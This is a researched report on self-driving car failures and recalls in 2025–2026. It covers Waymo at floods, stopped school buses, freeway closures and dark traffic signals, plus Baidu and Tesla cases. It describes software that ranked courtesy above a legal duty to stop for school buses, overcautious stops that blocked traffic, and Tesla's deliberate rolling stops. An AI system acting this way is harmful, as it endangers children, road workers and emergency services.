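Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It told reporters that weather alerts were only one of its inputs, but it did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. It was still working on software updates for flooded roads, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have announced a final remedy by November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says the company issued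 a software update after San Antonio, but the recall filing mentions only operating limits and map changes.

### Too much caution in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. On Oak Street, water spouting from manholes had covered two lanes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a robotaxi stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. Another robotaxi stood disabled at a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

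The car on Oak Street was safer than the one in San Antonio, but its stop caused a traffic jam and could have delayed any ambulance behind it. A driver with better judgement would have moved into the passable lane and continued. It is unclear whether the car stopped because Waymo had made the software more cautious, because a remote assistant had intervened, or because it had always behaved this way on slower streets.

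### Quick limits and slower software repairs

The four recalls differ in how quickly Waymo could act and in what it changed.

| Obstacle | Main fault | Remedy | Time from first cited incident to remedy on all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Predicted motion | Software | 32 days |
| Utility pole | Damage estimate, with a gap in the map | Software and map | 16 days |
| Gates and chains | Detection or response | Software | About two years |
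| Floodwater | Decision to continue after detection | Weather limits and map; final remedy pending | Same day for the interim limits |

Limits on operation are quick to impose because they don't change the driving software. Waymo can close a low-lying road to its whole fleet within hours, and the change can't make the cars worse at anything else. But limits reduce service, as they did for passengers in six cities in May. They also require someone to know in advance where the danger is. They work for a pole in an alley and partly for roads that often flood, but not for a burst pipe or a pickup being towed.

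A software change can cover hazards that nobody has mapped, but it affects every street at once. If Waymo makes its cars more cautious about water, they will enter fewer floods but stop for more puddles. Engineers have to test for both, which is one reason the work takes longer. To judge a final flood remedy, outsiders would need to know how often the cars enter water they should avoid and how often they stop for water they could cross. Waymo has published neither figure, and NHTSA's crash reports would not include the second because they leave out stops that cause no collision.

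## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta slowed or stopped for school buses that were loading or unloading children, then drove past while the buses' stop signs were still out. Waymo changed the software in November and filed a recall in December, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses in 2026. None of the known incidents caused a collision. In a similar failure later in San Antonio, a Waymo car slowed for floodwater it had detected, then drove into it.

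### What a stopped school bus requires of a driver

When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a small stop sign hinged to the left side of the bus. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a long bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. All 50 states require vehicles to stop for a bus that shows the lights and the stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The Texas law that the NTSB cites also requires drivers to remain stopped, and it applies to oncoming traffic on undivided roads.

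Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, head of transportation at the Austin Independent School District, said Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A driver may leave a stop sign as soon as the way is clear, but must wait at a school bus until it switches off its signals or moves away, even if no child is in sight.

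A school bus's stop sign is not on the stored map, so the perception system has to detect the bus's signals. The planner then has to keep the car stopped until they end, even if the lane ahead is clear and other traffic is going by.

### Atlanta, 22 September 2025

A driverless Waymo car prompted a federal investigation by driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The bus had its lights flashing and both arms extended, and students were getting off. The car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and turned left again to drive along its entire left side. The car passed the crossing control arm near the students and then the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving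 around a bus that month, and NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October.

Waymo initially told Reuters reporters Sriram and Shepardson that the car had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. It added that the car had driven slowly and kept a safe distance from the children.

That can explain only part of what the car did. The stop arm is on the left of a bus and the red lights face forwards and backwards, so the bus could have hidden them from a car on its right. But the car then crossed in front of the bus and drove down its left side towards the rear. By then the car's sensors should have had a clear view of the front lights and the stop arm, but it still did not stop.

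In its December recall report to NHTSA, Waymo described an event on the same date in different terms. It said a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own field monitoring and later judged it to be the first known result of the software fault behind the recall. The report does not name the city.

The Atlanta event and the one in the recall report were probably separate. The Atlanta car initially stopped, whereas the car in the recall report only slowed. NHTSA also learned of the Atlanta event from the media, though this is weaker evidence because Waymo could have found the event before it reached the news. If the events were separate, Waymo's recall chronology leaves out the one that started the investigation, and it is unclear whether the recalled fault played any part in it.

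If the two events were the same, Waymo changed its explanation. Failing to detect a bus's signals is a perception failure, but the recalled fault affected cars that were already yielding to a bus. Both problems could have contributed in Atlanta if, for example, the car stopped because the bus was in its way and the fault then made it move off. Waymo has not published enough about either event to settle the matter.

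### How an update made stopped cars drive on

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. This feature had existed for some time without causing problems at school buses.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released new driverless software with a changed method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. Based on Waymo's description in the recall report, the failure then went roughly like this:

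1. The car detected a school bus with its signals on and stopped, or began to stop.
2. The new prediction method produced an estimate of what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, was about to do.
3. From this estimate, the software determined that the car was probably in that vehicle's way.
4. The software gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped, and the car drove past the stop arm.

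Waymo did not disclose what the new method predicted. Most likely, the software wrongly predicted that a stopped bus would soon move. A robotaxi should make room for a bus that is about to pull out, but a bus with its red lights flashing will remain stopped.

A car could therefore perceive everything at a school bus correctly, including the stop sign, and still pass the bus illegally because the software ranked a courtesy above a legal duty. In the Phoenix pole crash, by contrast, the planner was using a damage score that was wrong from the start.

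The fault was also hard to find by testing one component at a time. The priority feature was old and had worked, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, since developers usually change such methods to improve accuracy. Only a test of the whole system, with a bus that kept its signals on long enough, would have shown that the two together made the car move. Waymo did not say in its report whether it had run such tests before the release.

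The August release cannot explain every incident, however. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven of them were not among those 12 citations. In Atlanta, the school district counted six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first case was in May, it happened three months before Waymo released the faulty software.

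### The hotfix and the request to stop at school hours

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed school buses with their stop arms out. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to issue an unscheduled software fix, which Waymo installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. After the fix, the software no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The release also included other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

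By 5 November, Waymo had told the Austin district that updates were in place. On 20 November the district's general counsel wrote back that five more violations had followed. These are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November, but they show that Waymo gave its assurance too early. By 1 December the district had recorded a 20th citation, and a district spokesperson quoted by CBS News said it came after the fix.

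In the same letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In one particularly alarming violation, a car passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to the letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

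NHTSA took up the request within days. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to stop service at those times, and whether it would file a recall for any software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, but the company kept its cars on the road at school hours. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN, "They did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating" (quoted in Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

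Waymo argued publicly that the repair had already worked. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). If so, suspending service might have made children slightly less safe, since some passengers would have travelled in cars driven by people instead.

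But two weeks of driving with the repair was a short time to establish this, and Waymo published no figures. The requested suspension covered just over eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours, so Waymo would have lost a good deal of business. A narrower limit, such as routing cars away from scheduled bus stops, might have addressed much of the concern with less lost business. Waymo accepted similar limits for flooded roads the following spring.

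Waymo and the district ran tests together in December. The district supplied a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for about four hours. According to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that the cars also had some trouble recognising active signals, which the November repair did not obviously address. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed the tests.

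By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo's cars, 19 in the first three months of the school year and five in the eight weeks after the letter. Schools were closed for about three of those eight weeks, so the rate fell from about one and a half violations per school week to about one. At the old rate, five school weeks would have produced about seven violations on average, and there would be five or fewer by chance more than a quarter of the time. The Austin figures are therefore compatible with a modest improvement or with none.

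### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best documented violation happened on 12 January 2026 at about 7:55 a.m., during hours when the district had asked Waymo not to operate. Its cause differed from the one Waymo had given in the recall. The NTSB, which opened an investigation that month, reconstructed the event from video.

A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided Austin road with two through lanes each way and a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was a clear day. An empty Waymo car was travelling in the opposite direction.

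| Order | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Waymo car stops, before any other vehicle does |
| 2 | Three cars overtake the bus in the lane beside it |
| 3 | The Waymo car sends a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" |
| 4 | A fourth car passes the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car |
| 5 | The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No" |
| 6 | The Waymo car drives past the bus with the stop arms still out |
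| 7 | The car behind it follows |

Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans. The Waymo car had performed better than the others until it received the wrong answer.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or a poor video feed might have shown them unlit, although the stop arms should have removed any doubt. Passing traffic may also have made it look as if the bus was not loading. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so it is unclear from the "No" which the assistant got wrong.

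One wrong "No" from an assistant was enough to send the car past children who were boarding a school bus. If the signals had been off and the assistant had wrongly answered "Yes", the empty car would only have waited a little longer. A more cautious design could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a school bus, or keep the car stopped whenever its sensors detect an extended stop arm. A second assistant would help less if both people were looking at the same unclear picture. The stop-arm rule would work only if the sensors detected the arm, and the NTSB has not said whether they did in this case.

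NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might be a weak point. Almost six weeks before the incident, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may go.

The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's account, which is preliminary and gives no probable cause. "Human error" is also an incomplete description because, although the remote assistant made a mistake, Waymo designed the question, chose who answered it and decided how much weight the answer carried. The November repair could not have prevented the failure, since it changed how the software ranked two goals and did not affect what the assistant in Michigan told the car.

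The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. It later added a 25 March incident, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). By September 2026 it had not determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in* reported that the agency initially expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman thought it could take up to two years.

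### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the investigation that began with the Atlanta bus. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA now wants to find out what caused them.

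News reports on the query mixed counts that measure different things. For instance, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but both figures were almost a year old. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count had reached nine by late January. It gives 23 for Austin, one fewer than the Austin district had reported earlier that month.

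| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the recalled fault | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | Violations recorded by cameras on its buses | 19 | Start of school year to 20 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | The same | 23 or 24 | Start of school year to January 2026 |
| Atlanta Public Schools | Violations | 6 | May to 11 November 2025 |
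| Atlanta Public Schools | The same | 9 | May 2025 to late January 2026 |
| NHTSA | Incidents from all sources | Confidential; most after 17 November 2025 | Not published |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some incidents twice. NHTSA's document lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks the manufacturer's reports and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The agency had also asked Waymo for a broader set of events than those that lead to tickets, including passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm or is finishing its stop.

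The finding that most incidents came after the repair is serious even without a total, because a repair that solved the problem should have left few incidents. But the cars did not necessarily pass buses more often than before. The later period may be longer, Waymo's fleet grew, and school districts and the company were watching more closely.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the violation, so some violations may not have led to citations. Waymo's claim is consistent with the incident of 25 March only if the company was counting from after that date or the incident never led to a citation.

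Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November, so at the January rate of about one violation per school week, Waymo would have expected around 20 citations there. If the claim of zero is accurate, the drop would be far too large to be chance and would suggest that changes to the software or to remote assistance after the recall had largely worked. The recall remedy could then have been inadequate even though the cars now behave well, and NHTSA could still require a new or broader recall to put the later changes on record.

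### How often human drivers pass stopped buses

Passing a stopped school bus is a common offence. In 2024 the Austin district put cameras on all 519 of its buses. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that the district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before that, and a little over 7,000 by January 2026. That is still about 39 per school day. He attributed the drop to fewer repeat offenders.

Waymo's cars committed a tiny share of these violations, but they also make up a tiny share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison would divide the violations by the number of times a driver came upon a stopped bus. Nobody has published that figure for human drivers. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week nationwide, but it has not said how often the buses had their signals on. NHTSA asked how many stopped buses each car had encountered, and Waymo's answer is not public. Waymo's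 safety board looked at human passing rates before it decided on the recall, so the company has presumably made some comparison.

Miles driven allow a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and other drivers. In the five school weeks after the district's letter, Waymo's cars committed about one of the roughly 195 violations each week, or 0.5%. In October 2025 they were driving about 2 million miles a week across all its cities. If Austin, one of five main cities, accounted for a fifth of that, Waymo's cars drove 400,000 miles a week there. Americans drive about 185 miles a week per person, or 185 million miles for a city of about a million people. Waymo would then account for about 0.2% of the driving in Austin, and its cars would have passed stopped buses more than twice as often per mile as other drivers.

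This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It rests on five violations and an assumed share of mileage, and robotaxis probably meet more buses per mile because they spend more time on city streets. It does not support Peña's claim, repeated in January, that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers that winter, though it does not prove they were worse. If the company has indeed had no citations since March, its cars have clearly done better than human drivers since then, at least in Austin, where every bus has a camera.

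Even a reliable violation rate would not measure how dangerous each violation was. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while driving past a bus, whereas a person who misses the flashing lights may also miss a child. This ability gives some protection, but a bus hides children about to step out from in front of it, and a stopped car does not have to detect them in time. A Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica school that January, but responsibility for that collision is a separate question because no stopped bus appears to have been involved.

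A $300 ticket is also less effective against Waymo than against a human driver. Austin's figures suggest that a ticket often persuades a person to stop for the next bus, but Waymo's cars will repeat a mistake until engineers find the cause and change the software or the remote assistants' procedures.

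## Waymo robotaxis at freeway closures and unlit traffic lights, 2025–2026

In April and May 2026, thirteen Waymo cars drove into construction zones where roadworks had closed freeway ramps and lanes. This happened on three dates, with several cars making the same mistake on the same day. The fleet had failed in the opposite way in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco and robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes while they waited for a person to confirm that they could go. In both cases, the stored map was correct for an ordinary day, and the cars had to detect that the road had changed.

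### Closed ramps in Phoenix and coned lanes in the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo said the cars had not recognised the signs. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of and response to closures.

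On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, who was probably in one of them, said his car tried to merge into other lanes on Highway 101, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and officers shouted at it to stop, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

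Waymo then suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) says a second video from Slade showed that a remote operator had taken over before the car entered the zone. Waymo's recall report mentions no such involvement.

Waymo also told reporters that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have driven through construction zones about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May, and 13 failures would be about one in 29,000. But the figure appears to include all construction zones, and many roadworks on city streets leave the car's lane open. Waymo has not published how often its cars met a closed freeway lane or ramp, which would be a more useful figure.

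### Failing to recognise a closure or giving it too little priority

Waymo said the defect occurred because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, inappropriately prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

A car that fails to recognise the zone, for example by missing the temporary signs in Phoenix, has made a perception error. Cones are a different problem, because a car can detect every cone and still miss the closure. Cones on a fast road may stand 30 metres apart, so software that treats each one as a separate obstacle will find ample room to drive between them. The software has to infer that the row of cones forms a boundary.

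The priority error arises in planning. Waymo did not name the other hazards, but merging traffic is a likely example. A car's lane might be about to end, with a lorry alongside and fast traffic coming up behind. Braking risks a rear-end collision, and the empty lane beyond the cones looks safer. Swerving between the cones could be right if it avoided an imminent crash, but the car should then slow down and stop. Waymo's cars could instead "drive at speed" through the zone.

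Slade's account is consistent with both causes. The car's attempts to merge suggest that surrounding traffic forced it towards the cones, and its acceleration suggests that the software then treated the closed lane as open road. Waymo did not say which cause applied to each of the seven cars. The right repair depends on the cause, as it did with the utility pole and the floodwater.

### Why one closure can catch several cars

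Because Waymo cars share software, their errors are less scattered than those of human drivers. A closure that misleads one car will probably mislead the next, as with the two robotaxis that hit the same towed pickup.

Suppose one human driver in 1,000 misreads any given closure, while Waymo's software misreads one closure in 1,000 but does so every time a car passes it. If ten vehicles of each type pass each of 1,000 closures, each group will make about ten errors. Nearly all the human errors will happen at different closures, but all ten robotaxi errors will happen at the same one. Real fleets fall somewhere between these two patterns, because traffic, light and lane position vary from car to car.

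An average error rate therefore hides some of the danger to road workers, since one crew may face car after car in a single shift. The seven events of 18 May may also reflect one weakness at one or two sites rather than seven separate failures. Waymo has not said how many sites were involved.

The same regularity should make repeat failures easier to prevent, because the first car to enter a closure shows where others may follow. But that car has not detected the closure, so a remote assistant, a passenger or the police must report the error, and Waymo must then keep other cars away.

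In a similar incident one evening in April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck at a closed Highway 101 on-ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). One had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and other cars, some with human drivers, followed it into the closure. The first car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, where Waymo then required a human driver. Waymo sent other robotaxis along different routes and said its staff cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

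### The repair and the November ban

Waymo decided on 8 June 2026 to issue a recall. The first version of its report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, covered 3,871 vehicles and described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, prioritise them more appropriately and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles in these zones, changed its procedures for planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

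The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It briefly moved onto the shoulder before officers blocked that too, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports the filing's count of events since 1 October, which completes the sequence below.

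| Dates in 2026 | Events | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving and improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed Bay Area lanes | Suspended freeway trips, then updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles | Tightened operating limits on 6 November |
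| 9 November | 3 | Entered coned-off construction zones | Added further limits on 10 and 11 November |

There were 13 events in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The June update had not solved the problem, but these counts are not enough to determine whether it lowered the rate, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The limits of 6 November also failed within three days.

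On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating cars on the state's freeways without a human behind the wheel. The agency said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). None of the closed-lane events listed in November caused a collision or injury. The DMV will lift the ban only after Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

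Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets and was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall, The Straits Times reported. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said road agencies were already working to send construction information directly to vehicles. This information could have helped with the planned closures in Phoenix if the schedules were accurate, but it would help less when police hold back traffic at short notice.

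### The construction pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, a robotaxi in Chongqing, China, made an error at a temporary closure and fell into a construction pit with a passenger inside. The car belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. The pit was three metres deep, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. Residents lowered a ladder, and the woman climbed out unharmed.

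A shop owner told a Chinese newspaper that the site had barriers and warning signs. Reuters verified the location of the videos but could not determine how the car got past the barriers, according to Gulf News' *Autonomous Baidu taxi plunges into construction pit, sparks safety debate in China*. The car might have failed to detect a barrier, misjudged one (as Waymo's cars had misjudged gates), or entered through a gap. Baidu replied that safety was its top priority and cited more than 100 million kilometres of operation without an accident for which it was liable, a record that does not show what the car detected.

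Apollo Go later had a fleet-wide failure too. GDN Online reported that it affected at least 100 cars and, citing local media, that some passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours. Some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Police had not yet established the cause.

### How Waymo's cars handled dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all vehicles stop and then take turns to go. But sometimes a car sends a request to remote assistance staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits until someone answers.

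Confirmation is useful because a signal that looks dark to a car's cameras may be off, or it may be working but hidden by glare. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is off and the cameras fail to detect the light of one working signal in 1,000. In 10 million approaches, the car would meet about 1,000 signals that were off and about 10,000 working signals that looked dark. If it treated them all as four-way stops, it could drive through a red light. But if a power cut has turned off 90% of the signals in a district, more than 99.9% of the signals that look dark are off.

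Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic signals failed at noon and that this caused no notable trouble for several hours (Waymo, 2026). At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. Confirmation requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

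### Why the requests piled up

A small team can serve a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide by March 2026. During the power cut, however, hundreds of cars had the same unusual problem at once.

If 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. At 120 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but a modest rise in demand can still cause long waits.

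Stopped cars also worsened the congestion, which could lead to more requests. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University. Telling one car to go doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for an answer, so someone has to clear them in the right order, which is hard when assistants treat each car as a separate case.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, which could have prevented requests from getting through. In its filing, Waymo blamed only the number of requests.

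Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline largely supports him, since Waymo kept carrying passengers for nearly an hour after requests had surged. But the confirmation rule was part of how the cars worked, and although it suited a small fleet, it had become a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company adopted the rule during early deployment and was still refining it to match the size of the fleet.

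### How many cars stalled

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, but some news reports and a city summary treated the figure as a count of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

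The count can overstate how often cars needed help, because it includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers' behaviour. Waymo says only an expert review can establish whether a car needed help. The count can also understate the disruption, because a two-hour stop adds no more to it than a two-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

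In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had moved two more. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the cars could usually handle them.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

During the power cut, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

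A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said that even when firefighters reached Waymo's remote operators, the operators sometimes could not move a stalled car, so crews had to move it themselves.

Stopping is often the safest choice for a single car when its software cannot determine how to proceed, which is why Waymo's software waits for an answer. But if hundreds of cars stop during the same emergency, they can block a route that an ambulance needs, even if stopping was reasonable for each car at its own junction.

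### What Waymo changed

Alerts now warn Waymo staff when cars suddenly send more requests about unlit signals. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there are more likely to treat a signal that looks dark as off and send fewer requests. The approach is sensible, but the marked area has to be accurate. If power has returned to a street that is still marked, a car may treat a working signal hidden by glare as a four-way stop.

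Fewer confirmation requests also mean that humans check fewer of the software's decisions. These checks can catch some of its errors, although a remote assistant in the Austin school-bus case gave a car the wrong answer. Waymo has not published how often the requests prevented a mistake at an unlit traffic light.

Waymo also said it had given its hotline staff more training, introduced a way to rank urgent problems and improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figure for additional staff at the hearing. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, but the company would not commit to that at the hearing.

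California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and allow officials to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the rules set new standards for remote operations staff. An order to stay away could help even when a car has not detected anything unusual, but only if the company can still contact its cars.

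Waymo has not shown how the new measures would perform in another power cut as large as December's. Its cars disrupted San Francisco traffic again during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood submitted a letter of inquiry, KQED reported. However, crowds and road closures pose different problems from unlit traffic lights.

Police officers also direct traffic by hand at junctions during large power cuts, and a separate Waymo recall in November 2026 concerned how its cars respond to officers' signals. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The car moved off without permission once the way ahead looked clear, and collided with another vehicle. Its software had recognised the signal, but the car did not keep following it while the officer was out of view. Waymo finished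 installing a correction on 6 November.

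## Tesla vehicles at red lights, stop signs and school-zone limits, 2022–2026

A car can recognise a traffic signal and still fail to obey it, as the Waymo car did when it moved off without an officer's permission. From October 2020 until early 2022, Tesla deliberately allowed this kind of failure by giving drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system an optional setting that let the car roll through stop signs.

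### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 cars with FSD Beta, as the company then called the system. These cars could pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph if several conditions held:

- The driver had turned the setting on.
- The car was already moving at less than 5.6 mph.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.
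- The car had a sufficient view of the junction.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla's rolling-stop setting applied only after the software had correctly identified an all-way stop, so the car broke the law without misreading the intersection. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, and the danger was small. A car moving at 5.6 mph can stop in about 40 centimetres under hard braking, and Tesla knew of no collisions.

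Still, the last condition depended on the software detecting every relevant road user. If it missed a cyclist, the car would fail to give way and would also skip the stop. A full stop would have given the sensors another second or two to find the cyclist, and the cyclist time to see what the car was doing.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the setting and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The repair was easy because engineers had written the rule and could switch it off.

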